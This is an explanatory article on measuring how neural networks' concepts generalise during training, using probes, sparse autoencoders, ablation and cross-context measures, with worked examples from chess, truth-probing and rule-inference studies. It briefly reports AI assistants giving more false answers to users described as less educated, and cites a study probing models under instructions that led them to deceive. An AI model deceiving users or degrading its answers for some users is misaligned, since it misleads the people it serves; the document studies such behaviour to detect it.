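# Measuring from internal activations how well a neural network's concepts generalise as it trains

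## What does it mean for a network to learn a concept more deeply?

A neural network can learn a concept narrowly or broadly. Partway through training, a language model may separate true sentences from false ones only when the sentences are short and about well-known places. With more training, it may do so across many subjects and phrasings. To measure this change, researchers save copies of the network as it trains and examine the numbers each copy computes while producing an answer. From these numbers, they try to work out how well a concept will generalise to inputs unlike those in the training data.

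A neural network is a calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. It runs in stages called layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list for the next. The list that a layer produces for a given input is an activation, and in a large language model it has thousands of entries. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates the process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers, which also move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Finally, the readout turns the last list into a probability for every possible next token, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana".

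Training sets a network's parameters. A language model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training program compares this prediction with the actual word to compute the loss, a number that grows with the error. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word, so it is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on a batch of examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Researchers with a series of checkpoints can run the same sentences through each one and compare the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits public series of checkpoints, such as those of the Pythia language models, with making systematic study of training possible.

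A network can reach a low loss on the training examples by memorising them, so developers also test it on examples they held back. If those resemble the training examples, the test is in-distribution. For example, a network trained on sentences about where some cities are might be tested on sentences of the same form about other cities. An out-of-distribution test changes the examples systematically, such as by adding "not" to every sentence or switching from cities to arithmetic.

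### Directions, probes and features

Looking for a concept in a single artificial neuron, which is one entry of the activation, often fails because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues describe, is superposition, in which the network encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore treat the whole activation as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and look for a direction in that space along which the concept varies. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the point for the Matterhorn might lie far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "symmetry" at once, and perhaps along one for "Matterhorn" too.

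A network can be expected to represent concepts along straight lines because a layer computes largely with weighted sums, and one weighted sum is enough to read off a position along a line. Later layers can therefore use a concept in this form with little computation. Word-prediction networks showed the pattern in 2013, when the list of numbers for "king" minus the list for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects exceptions to this pattern. Some language models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. The mathematical results that predict straight directions cover only the last layer. How the concept is defined also matters. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell white pieces from black ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but could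 tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces with 99%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear encoding is well defined only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. By that rule, each checkpoint counts as a new model, so researchers who find a direction at one checkpoint need to check it again at the next.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations, without changing the network. To study the concept of truth, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran language models on true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]." and saved the activation at the full stop ending each one. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and answers "true" when the score is positive. Fitting the probe means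 choosing w and b so that its answers match the labels. The simplest choice of w is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

Training a probe requires somebody to think of the concept first and label examples of it, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary and the z's are their strengths. Its training penalises the squared reconstruction error and the total size of the z's. The second penalty pushes most of the z's to zero, so each activation uses only a few dictionary entries, even though the dictionary has many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Researchers call these entries features. They try to name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate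 it, but sometimes no ordinary name fits. Conversely, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that a dictionary often has no small set of features for the concept a researcher wants.

Ablation changes the activation instead of only reading it. To remove a direction w, researchers replace h with h − (h·w / w·w)w, which deletes the component of h along w and leaves the rest unchanged. They then run the remaining layers on the result and compare the output with the original. If the answers get worse, the network was relying on something along that direction. An unchanged output is less conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may carry the same information elsewhere, and that the removal may leave part of the concept behind or damage a neighbouring one.

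### Four claims about one concept

A network has learned a concept more deeply when the concept holds and works in a wider range of contexts. That definition packs together four claims, and it is easy to offer evidence for one as if it settled another:

- A probe can decode the concept from the activations.
- The encoding holds across contexts.
- The network uses the concept.
- The network behaves correctly on unfamiliar inputs.

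A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities could label new ones almost perfectly and still be detecting something other than truth. "Paris" and "France" occur together in text more often than "Paris" and "Japan", so the probe could succeed even if the network encoded only how strongly two names go together. Marks and Tegmark call this rival concept "close association". Herrmann and Levinstein add others that coincide with truth on almost any usable set of statements, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners.

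Negating a statement reverses its truth but keeps the association between its terms. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes shuffling correct pairs, such as Paris and France, to get incorrect ones, such as Paris and Japan, and then stating every pair both with and without "not". A toy network could represent these statements with activations that have just two entries, one for truth and one for association.

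| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 |

Either column gives the right answer on the two affirmative statements. A probe that subtracts their average false activation from their average true one gets the direction (2, 2), which weights truth and association equally. Both negated statements score zero along this direction, so the probe can only guess. A probe that read association alone would get every negation wrong. If the probe learns from all four statements, the association cancels out and the direction becomes (2, 0), which depends only on truth.

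Truth is easy to confuse with probability in real models. In LLaMA-2-70B, a language model from Meta, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth of a statement about a city and the log probability the model assigns to it correlate at 0.85 for affirmative statements and at −0.63 for negated ones.

The encoding holds across contexts only if one direction represents truth in all of them, with the same sign. If the direction flips from one subject to another, Herrmann and Levinstein count it as a different code. The toy network meets this standard because its truth column is correct in every row. A network with only the association column does not, although a probe on affirmative statements could not distinguish the two networks. So when a truth probe fails on negation, as some early ones did, the network may lack a common truth direction, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction because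 its training sentences did not rule it out. To separate these explanations, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fits probes on affirmative statements in six subjects, tests them on the matching negations, and repeats this on models of increasing ability. If the same kind of probe transfers in one model but not in another, the probe alone does not explain the failure.

A network can encode a concept in a perfectly general way without using that encoding to produce its output. Given the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Such a network could have a truth direction in its middle layers that generalises to every subject but has no effect on that prediction. Showing that a network uses an encoding requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark gave a model a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by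 an unmarked one that places Chicago in Canada. They then copied in single activations from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. Only a few activations moved it, including those at the end of the statement.

A network can use a concept and still behave wrongly. It may lack the fact in question, a problem Marks and Tegmark avoided by using only statements their models very likely understood. Something else in the input may also override the concept. For example, they cite a finding that AI assistants give more false answers when the prompt describes a less-educated user. Inputs that are unfamiliar to a probe may also be familiar to the network. Negated sentences are out-of-distribution for a probe trained on affirmative ones, but the language model has trained on a huge number of negations. The probe's success on such sentences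 is evidence about how the network encodes the concept, but it does not yet show how the network will behave on inputs that are new to it.

The four claims also don't form a ranking in which each implies the ones below it. A network with a separate truth direction for each subject could answer correctly in all of them without a shared encoding, and a network that encodes a concept along a curve could use it well even though a linear probe finds little. Three of the claims closely resemble the standards that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy corresponds to decoding, while coherence (consistent treatment of negations and rephrasings) and uniformity (one code for all subjects) both concern the encoding across contexts. They add that a network can meet each standard to a degree, which suits a quantity that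 changes over training.

| Claim | Measurement that bears on it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the concept | Accuracy of a probe on new examples of the kind it learned from | Whether the probe reads the concept or something that coincides with it |
| The encoding holds across contexts | Accuracy of a probe trained in some contexts and tested in others; cosine between the concept's directions in two contexts | Whether the network uses the encoding |
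| The network uses the concept | Change in the output after ablation or another intervention | Whether the output is right, and whether the use extends to other contexts |
| Behaviour is right on unfamiliar inputs | Accuracy on out-of-distribution tests | How the network reaches its answers, and so how it will do on the next unfamiliar kind |

The two measurements for encoding across contexts can disagree. In the toy network, the direction from the affirmative statements is (2, 2) and the one from the negated statements is (2, −2). Their cosine is zero, the value expected if the two contexts had nothing in common, but a single truth direction classifies all four statements correctly.

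Depth here refers to how broadly a concept's encoding generalises as the network's parameters change during training, not to the number of layers. Encodings also change from layer to layer within one trained network. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities and the direction separating their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned in later layers. Those changes occur in a single pass, with the parameters fixed. Over training, by contrast, a late checkpoint may hold the broader concept at the same layer where an early one held the narrow version.

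### Why test scores are not enough

The other three claims matter even though correct behaviour is what people ultimately want. A test score covers only the inputs in the test, and networks with the same score can have different concepts inside.

Kumar, Clune and Lehman (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that each draw a single image. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search and others from conventional training, and both kinds produced the same image from very different internal representations. In the conventionally trained networks, related concepts were disconnected and unrelated ones entangled. The task is tiny, and because the images match, the comparison can't show that this disorder does any harm. Kumar and colleagues raise harm to generalisation as a possibility. A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), also rejects the assumption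 that low loss guarantees good representations, but it accepts grokking (a rise in test accuracy long after the network has fitted its training data) as strong evidence of good representations in arithmetic tasks.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents by reward to reach an object of one colour and one shape, such as a red cross. In training, "go to red crosses", "go to crosses" and "go to red things" all earn the same reward, so the training score cannot be used to distinguish them. The study then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 runs per pairing. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted to some of the pairings, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Shape tended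 to influence the choices more than colour, although the reward had not favoured either.

The maze work is the worked example for a research agenda, *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* (2026). Developers can collect evidence only on inputs that are safe to try, but they need to predict behaviour on inputs that may not be. The agenda warns that one pattern of behaviour fits several different sets of motives, which it calls behavioural degeneracy. It adds that a network's concepts may also differ slightly from the intended ones, and that the difference may show only after release. Because behaviour at the end of training is not enough to identify its inner causes, the agenda proposes modelling how those causes develop throughout training. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot et al., 2025) derives bounds on what an agent's past behaviour can reveal about its behaviour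 in new environments, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

Brown and Young found the network's preference for shape by observing its behaviour, without examining its internal activations. Where researchers can easily test a network in an unfamiliar situation, they should do so. The case for examining activations depends on the situations they cannot test or have not thought of.

The agenda places its constructs "a layer below behaviour and above internals" and aims to predict them from the training history alone, without reading activations, in part because the most ambitious attempts to explain a network's mechanisms may take too long. Tracking one concept across checkpoints is a much smaller job than explaining a whole network, and it can reveal a difference, such as that between truth and association, before the difference appears in any output. But this method also runs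 into degeneracy, because two concepts that agree on every sentence chosen for the probe look the same in the activations too.

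## What does a probe show when it is applied throughout training?

A probe fitted to one layer of one checkpoint gives a single accuracy. Repeating the fit for every layer of every saved checkpoint gives a grid of accuracies, from which researchers can read roughly when a concept became decodable and in which layers. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose inputs and label each one for the concept, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples so that guessing scores 50%.
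2. Run every input through every checkpoint and save the activation h at each layer.
3. For each layer and checkpoint, fit a linear classifier to part of the inputs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the inputs held back.
5. Plot the accuracy by layer and training step.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which turns the probe's score w·h + b into a probability p that the input is a positive example:

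p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives about 0.88. The fit brings p near 1 for the positive examples and near 0 for the negative ones. But when an activation has more entries than there are training examples, some choice of weights will usually fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore regularise the probe by adding a penalty for large weights, such as λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). A larger λ pushes more weights to zero. They pick λ by trying a few values on a separate set of inputs.

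### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never trained on human games, so any human chess concept in its activations must have come from self-play. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in checkpoints spread over a million training steps. The network has 20 main layers, each producing 16,384 numbers.

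Labelling was easy because a program can compute many chess concepts from the position on the board, such as whether a player still has both bishops. The study took some concepts from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of its own. It trained each probe on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games. For numerical concepts, it fitted a linear regression and reported r², the share of the variation that the probe predicts.

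The resulting charts, which McGrath and colleagues call what-when-where plots, have training step on one axis and layer on the other. Probe accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around step 32,000. Probes could barely predict Stockfish's overall score for a position at first, but by step 64,000 their r² exceeded 0.75 from about the tenth layer on. A second training run gave very similar plots.

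The results depended on the layer as much as on the training step. In well-trained checkpoints, threats and the balance of material were most readable in an early layer, and their readability then dropped steeply. Later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or they may have encoded it in a way that a linear probe misses. The plots don't show which, but probing only the last layer would have missed these concepts.

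A rise in probe accuracy during training means that a weighted sum of a layer's activations can extract the information more easily. Training cannot add information about the position, because the layer computes its activations from the board. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes directly to the network's input. Those probes could already read piece counts, so a high score for piece counts is not evidence of learning.

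They also examined the probe's largest errors on the Stockfish score. In all 12 extreme cases where the prediction favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation code can leave out a capture like this because the engine's search handles it separately. The probe seems to have learned a concept close to the labelled one but not identical to it, and its high average score did not reveal the difference.

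### Trustworthiness at 360 checkpoints

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, applied the same procedure to a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 360 checkpoints released by the LLM360 project. They chose five aspects of trustworthiness and a labelled dataset for each:

- For reliability, the probe had to separate true answers from false ones.
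- For toxicity, it had to separate toxic statements about minority groups from harmless ones.
- For privacy, the labels marked whether a text was privacy-aware.
- For fairness, they marked whether a sentence was fair or stereotyped.
- For robustness, they marked whether a sentence was in its original form or had 5% of its letters switched between upper and lower case.

The study trained classifiers on the activation at the last token of each text, using four fifths of the examples for training. It trained 11,520 classifiers for each aspect, covering all 32 layers. Accuracy rose during the first part of pretraining and then fluctuated. Classifiers trained on the middle layers were the most accurate.

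Qian and colleagues conclude that a model can already distinguish these concepts early in pretraining. But the labels are narrower than their names suggest. The robustness probe detects unusual capitalisation, and a model could encode that perfectly and still make mistakes on text that contains it.

The study also took the difference between the average positive and average negative activations at a checkpoint halfway through pretraining, and added a multiple of it to the activations of a finished chat model. The chat model's truthfulness score rose from 0.39 to 0.73 on a set of questions that often draw false answers. The direction found halfway through pretraining could therefore still influence answers after the rest of training, although this does not prove that the unmodified model relies on it.

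The long flat stretch in these curves is hard to interpret because a probe near the ceiling on accuracy can't show further improvement. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports this problem in OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with checkpoints every 1,000 steps. A probe that separated morally loaded sentences ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman") averaged 94% accuracy across the layers by step 4,000, and this average hardly changed over the next 32,000 steps.

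To detect changes after that point, the study added random noise to the activations and recorded how much was needed to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%. This amount fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which could mean that the encoding became more fragile, but it also depends on how large the activations are. After rescaling to remove that effect, the amount stayed roughly flat, between 13.8 and 15.0, so the plateau may be real for this concept.

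Other probes take much longer to level off. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) used a task of telling whether the earlier statements in a prompt were all true or all false. Accuracy climbed steadily between steps 3,000 and 80,000 in Pythia-6.9B.

### Why high accuracy can mislead

Part of the difference between early and late concepts comes from the test sentences. Reblitz-Richardson probed for four distinctions and also measured how well a simple classifier could draw each distinction from the words alone.

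| Sentences to tell apart | Accuracy from words alone | Step at which the probe reached 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded or neutral | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Positive or negative in sentiment | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral or immoral depending on context, such as lying to protect or to humiliate a brother | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

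The concepts "emerged" in order of how easily they can be identified from words alone, with the easiest first. For the first two, words alone score above the 70% threshold, so a probe could pass it using only vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the case for the third concept on a different test, in which the probe had to work on kinds of sentence it had not been trained on.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a general rule. The floor is the score that simple properties of the input already allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The informative quantity is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

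(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.8 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.9 is halfway between them. Garg computed floors for several well-known results. On most of Marks and Tegmark's sets of true and false statements, short runs of letters and words predict the labels no better than chance. But on their two sets of number comparisons, the floor is 0.97 to 0.99, so a nearly perfect truth probe there is hardly evidence of anything. For the Othello model, the floor is 0.80, the score from knowing who placed each disc without working out which discs later flipped. The linear probe for black and white pieces scores 0.74, below this floor, while the one for "my" and "your" pieces scores far above its own floor of 0.81.

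The floor depends on the inputs and labels, not on the network, so it is a horizontal line across the training plot. Below that line, a rising curve may show only that the input words are becoming easier to read from the activations.

A probe can also learn the task by itself. For example, a probe that can recognise the word "dog" in an activation can memorise that "dog" is a noun. To measure how much a probe can memorise, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. Because these labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. The paper defines selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

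On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Because the second probe did almost as well on random labels, its accuracy on real ones is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

An untrained network can produce high accuracy too. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but gave random weights to the layers that combine words into context, and then fitted the same linear probe:

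| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Training the second layer raised the probe's accuracy by 0.3 points and its selectivity by 10.8 points. Selectivity rose more because individual words are harder to recognise in the trained layer, so the probe has to use other information. Unlike Garg's floor, the control score varies with the activations, so researchers need to measure it again at each checkpoint.

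Selectivity corrects for one shortcut, memorising a label for each word. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it has a single label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is therefore a pure memoriser, and that the task looks little like language. The method also needs adapting for whole sentences. If every sentence appears only once and gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises will help on the held-out sentences, so the control score will be about 50% for any probe, however flexible.

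A useful control must reproduce the shortcut that the researcher suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position.

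Probes for truth do little better than chance on an untrained network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations for statements about which class an animal belongs to. The probes had AUROCs of 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.58. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. With the pretrained weights, all four probes scored 1.0. The contrast with parts of speech makes sense, because recognising words is enough to guess most parts of speech but not to know whether a particular animal is a mammal. So the probes did not create the truth direction out of random activations, though they may be detecting another concept that pretraining produces, such as the association between two names.

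A rise in accuracy is much more convincing when it is backed by several controls. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested when Pythia-6.9B encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, using prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". It compared the main probe with one fitted at step 0, one given only the words of the prompt and one given random numbers. Prompts with the same noun were never split between training and test data, so no probe was tested on a noun it had been trained on. The main probe was close to perfect by step 512, while the probes on words and on random numbers stayed near chance.

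He and colleagues used similar controls on the readout's weights, which include one list of numbers for each word. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy across 35 word categories, such as animals, rose from 0.499 at initialisation to 0.874 at the end of training. Early on, some categories could be predicted from features such as a word's frequency and length, but from step 512 the weights were better predictors than those features.

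### Refitting the probe or keeping it fixed

The AlphaZero study and the 360-checkpoint study both fitted a new probe at every checkpoint. Fitting one probe and applying the same w and b throughout can give a very different curve. Suppose a network's activations have two entries, and the network encodes truth in the first entry at one checkpoint and in the second entry at a later one. A refitted probe labels every statement correctly at both checkpoints, but a probe kept from the earlier checkpoint does no better than chance at the later one, even though truth is as easy to read as before.

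When a probe refitted at each checkpoint becomes more accurate, the classes have become easier to separate along some direction. That direction may change between checkpoints, and may even come to represent a different concept. For example, if truth and association coincide in the labelled sentences, the probe could pick up association at an early checkpoint and truth at a later one, and the accuracy curve might still look smooth. When a probe fitted only at the end of training scores higher on successive checkpoints, the activations are approaching their final arrangement along that one direction. Its low scores at early checkpoints do not show that the concept was absent.

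The way a network encodes information can change quickly during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The study then fitted, without labels, a map from the new activations back to the old ones, using a matrix multiplication and an added constant. This restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, so the network still encoded the information, but differently. Rotating the activations accounted for only about half of the drift.

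The result is less clear-cut in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026). The prompts assign a task to each of several named entities, add some distracting text and then ask for one entity's task, which the probe has to read from the activation. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on rewards for writing code. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with a fixed probe and to 0.792 with a refitted one. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, so the fixed probe had partly gone out of date. They warn that one can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from the representation moving and how much from information being lost.

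McGrath and colleagues fitted every probe in the same way, so, as they argued, any change in accuracy had to come from AlphaZero's activations. But a small change in the activations can make the fitted probe point in a quite different direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) measured this problem across different instructions to a model instead of different checkpoints. Within pairs of instructions under which the model deceived about equally often, the median difference in AUROC was 0.335 for refitted truth probes and 0.025 for a fixed direction.

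A fixed direction can perform worse than a refitted probe. When the same study fitted a direction on one task and tested it on another, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A score so far below 0.5 means the direction usually ranked the two classes the wrong way round. The new task had changed the probe's context, which can make a probe fail even when the network has not trained any further.

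## Does the learned concept carry over to new contexts?

A truth probe can label new sentences about cities almost perfectly and then fail when the sentences contain "not". Researchers check whether a concept's encoding holds across contexts by training a probe in some contexts and testing it in others. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to recordings from those two brain regions and named the resulting accuracy cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). The usual test trains a probe on some examples from every context and tests it on other examples from the same contexts, so the probe can pass by learning a different cue for each context. In a CCGP test, the probe can't learn the cue for the test context because it sees no examples from that context during training.

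Suppose there are m contexts, and let A(c→c′) be the accuracy in context c′ of a probe trained only in context c. CCGP is the average over all ordered pairs of different contexts:

CCGP = (1 / m(m − 1)) · Σ A(c→c′), summed over all c ≠ c′

Some versions train on several contexts at once and hold out one.

The parallelism score, from the same paper, compares the concept's directions without fitting a probe. For each context c, let v_c be the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. The score is the average cosine between these directions:

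PS = (2 / m(m − 1)) · Σ (v_c · v_c′) / (|v_c| |v_c′|), summed over all pairs c < c′

It is 1 if the concept has the same direction in every context and 0 if the directions are all at right angles. With two contexts, it is −1 if the directions are opposite.

Consider a toy network whose activations have two entries. The table gives the average activation for four kinds of sentence at two checkpoints.

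| Sentence | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, false | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Affirmative, true | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Negated, false | (0, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Negated, true | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

At the early checkpoint, a probe trained on all four kinds can add the two entries. The sum is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, so the probe scores 100%. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences uses only the first entry, which is 0 for every negated sentence, so it performs at chance on negations. Training on negations and testing on affirmatives gives the same result, so CCGP is 50%. The two directions, (2, 0) and (0, 2), are perpendicular, so the parallelism score is 0.

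At the late checkpoint, the direction is (2, 0) in both contexts, CCGP is 100% and the parallelism score is 1. The network still distinguishes negated sentences from affirmative ones, but it uses the second entry, where the difference doesn't interfere with truth. The pooled probe scores 100% at both checkpoints, so a plot of its accuracy would not show this change.

CCGP and the parallelism score can also give different results. If the negated sentences in the late network lay at (3, 1) when false and (5, 1) when true, the direction from false to true would still be (2, 0) and the parallelism score would still be 1. But the affirmative probe, whose boundary is at 0, would classify them all as true and score 50%. Subtracting each context's average activation first removes this shift, as Marks and Tegmark did. This makes the test a little easier because it requires a sample of sentences from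 the new context.

The parallelism score can also be low when the probe generalises well. If the two directions were 60 degrees apart, the score would be only 0.5, but the affirmative probe would still label both kinds of negated sentence correctly as long as individual activations stayed close to their averages.

### Small networks during training

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, computed both measures while training networks with a single hidden layer. The networks were trained to sort four random clusters of inputs into two classes of two clusters each. Some networks used tanh, which squeezes each neuron's weighted sum to between −1 and 1, and others used ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero.

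In both kinds of network, a probe could read the class accurately, and its accuracy rose during training. But only the tanh networks developed high CCGP and a high parallelism score. The ReLU networks kept much more of the original arrangement of the four clusters.

The slopes of the two activation functions explain the difference. Training changes a neuron's weights in response to an input only if a small change in the weighted sum would change the neuron's output. A ReLU neuron has a slope of zero for inputs that leave it inactive, so it learns only from inputs that already activate it and may specialise in one cluster. A tanh neuron has its smallest slope for inputs to which it already responds strongly, so training mostly strengthens its response to the other cluster of the same class, until it responds similarly to both.

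The tanh networks lost other information in the process. Probes for groupings of the clusters that the task did not use became less accurate as the tanh networks trained, but more accurate as the ReLU networks trained. High CCGP for one concept can therefore mean that the network has discarded distinctions that another task would need. Both measures stayed low in both the tanh and ReLU networks when Alleman and colleagues arranged the clusters so that no straight boundary between the inputs could separate the classes.

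A rise in the parallelism score can accompany better behaviour on new combinations of familiar rules. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) built a task from four logical, four sensory and four motor rules. Each of the task's 64 contexts combines one rule of each type. For example, if the rules are "both", "red" and a particular finger, the network has to check whether both stimuli are red and respond with that finger. To compute the score for "both" against "either", they compared the direction between their activations across all 16 combinations of sensory and motor rules.

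The networks first practised simpler tasks that used one or two rules, and then faced the full three-rule task without any training on it.

| Practice before the full task | Accuracy on the full task (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| One-rule tasks | 32% |
| Two-rule tasks | 71% |
| Both | 92% |

As networks practised both kinds of task, their parallelism score and their accuracy on the full task rose together, with a correlation of 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that the parallel directions directly helped the networks generalise. The correlation doesn't establish this, because anything else that improved steadily with practice would also correlate with accuracy. Also, networks that practised only two-rule tasks reached 71% accuracy and networks that practised both kinds reached 92%, but their parallelism scores did not differ significantly, so something other than parallel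 directions must account for much of that gap.

### Inferring a hidden rule in language models

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied the same measures to 11 open models from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On each trial, the model reads a made-up word such as "baf" and chooses "left" or "right". The prompt then adds the correct response and the reward. Each of the four words has a correct response, and from time to time all four responses flip without warning. A model that infers the flip from its first mistake can answer correctly for the other words straight away, while a model that only memorises responses has to relearn each word.

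The study sorted sessions by whether the model's next response to a different word was right more often than chance. It then measured how the activations encoded the hidden context, which determined which of the two sets of responses applied. Here CCGP is the accuracy of a context probe trained on one pair of words and tested on another.

| Measure for the hidden context | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
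|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an ordinary probe | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| CCGP | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The identity of the word, by contrast, had a CCGP of about 0.99 in both groups, so the difference between the groups was specific to the variable the model had to infer. The context also became easier to read with an ordinary probe, so the difference was not purely one of generality. Larger models showed inference more often and tended to have stronger context geometry, so part of the gap may come from comparing different models.

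Zeng and Wang avoided that problem by fine-tuning the models (training them further on a narrow dataset) and comparing each with its original version. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1% after training on task sequences with new made-up words. The score for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666 on a version of CCGP that varied the response and the reward instead of the word, and the parallelism score rose from 0.481 to 0.638.

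Training the original models to make the directions for context, response and reward parallel, with no penalty for wrong predictions, raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2%. Applying the constraint to the lower third of the layers barely improved accuracy, while applying it to the upper third improved accuracy by about 21 percentage points. This is better evidence than a correlation that the geometry helps. But computing the penalty for non-parallel directions requires grouping activations by their true context, response and reward, so the models also received information about the structure of the task.

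### Truth across subjects and phrasings

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes transfer between very different sets of statements, using LLaMA-2 models of three sizes. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The letter patterns that Garg found in the number comparisons can't explain this transfer, because they don't help classify statements about Spanish vocabulary.

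To check that the probes were not detecting plausibility, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These other probes did well on the Spanish statements, where probable sentences are usually true, but worse than chance on some sets where probable sentences are usually false.

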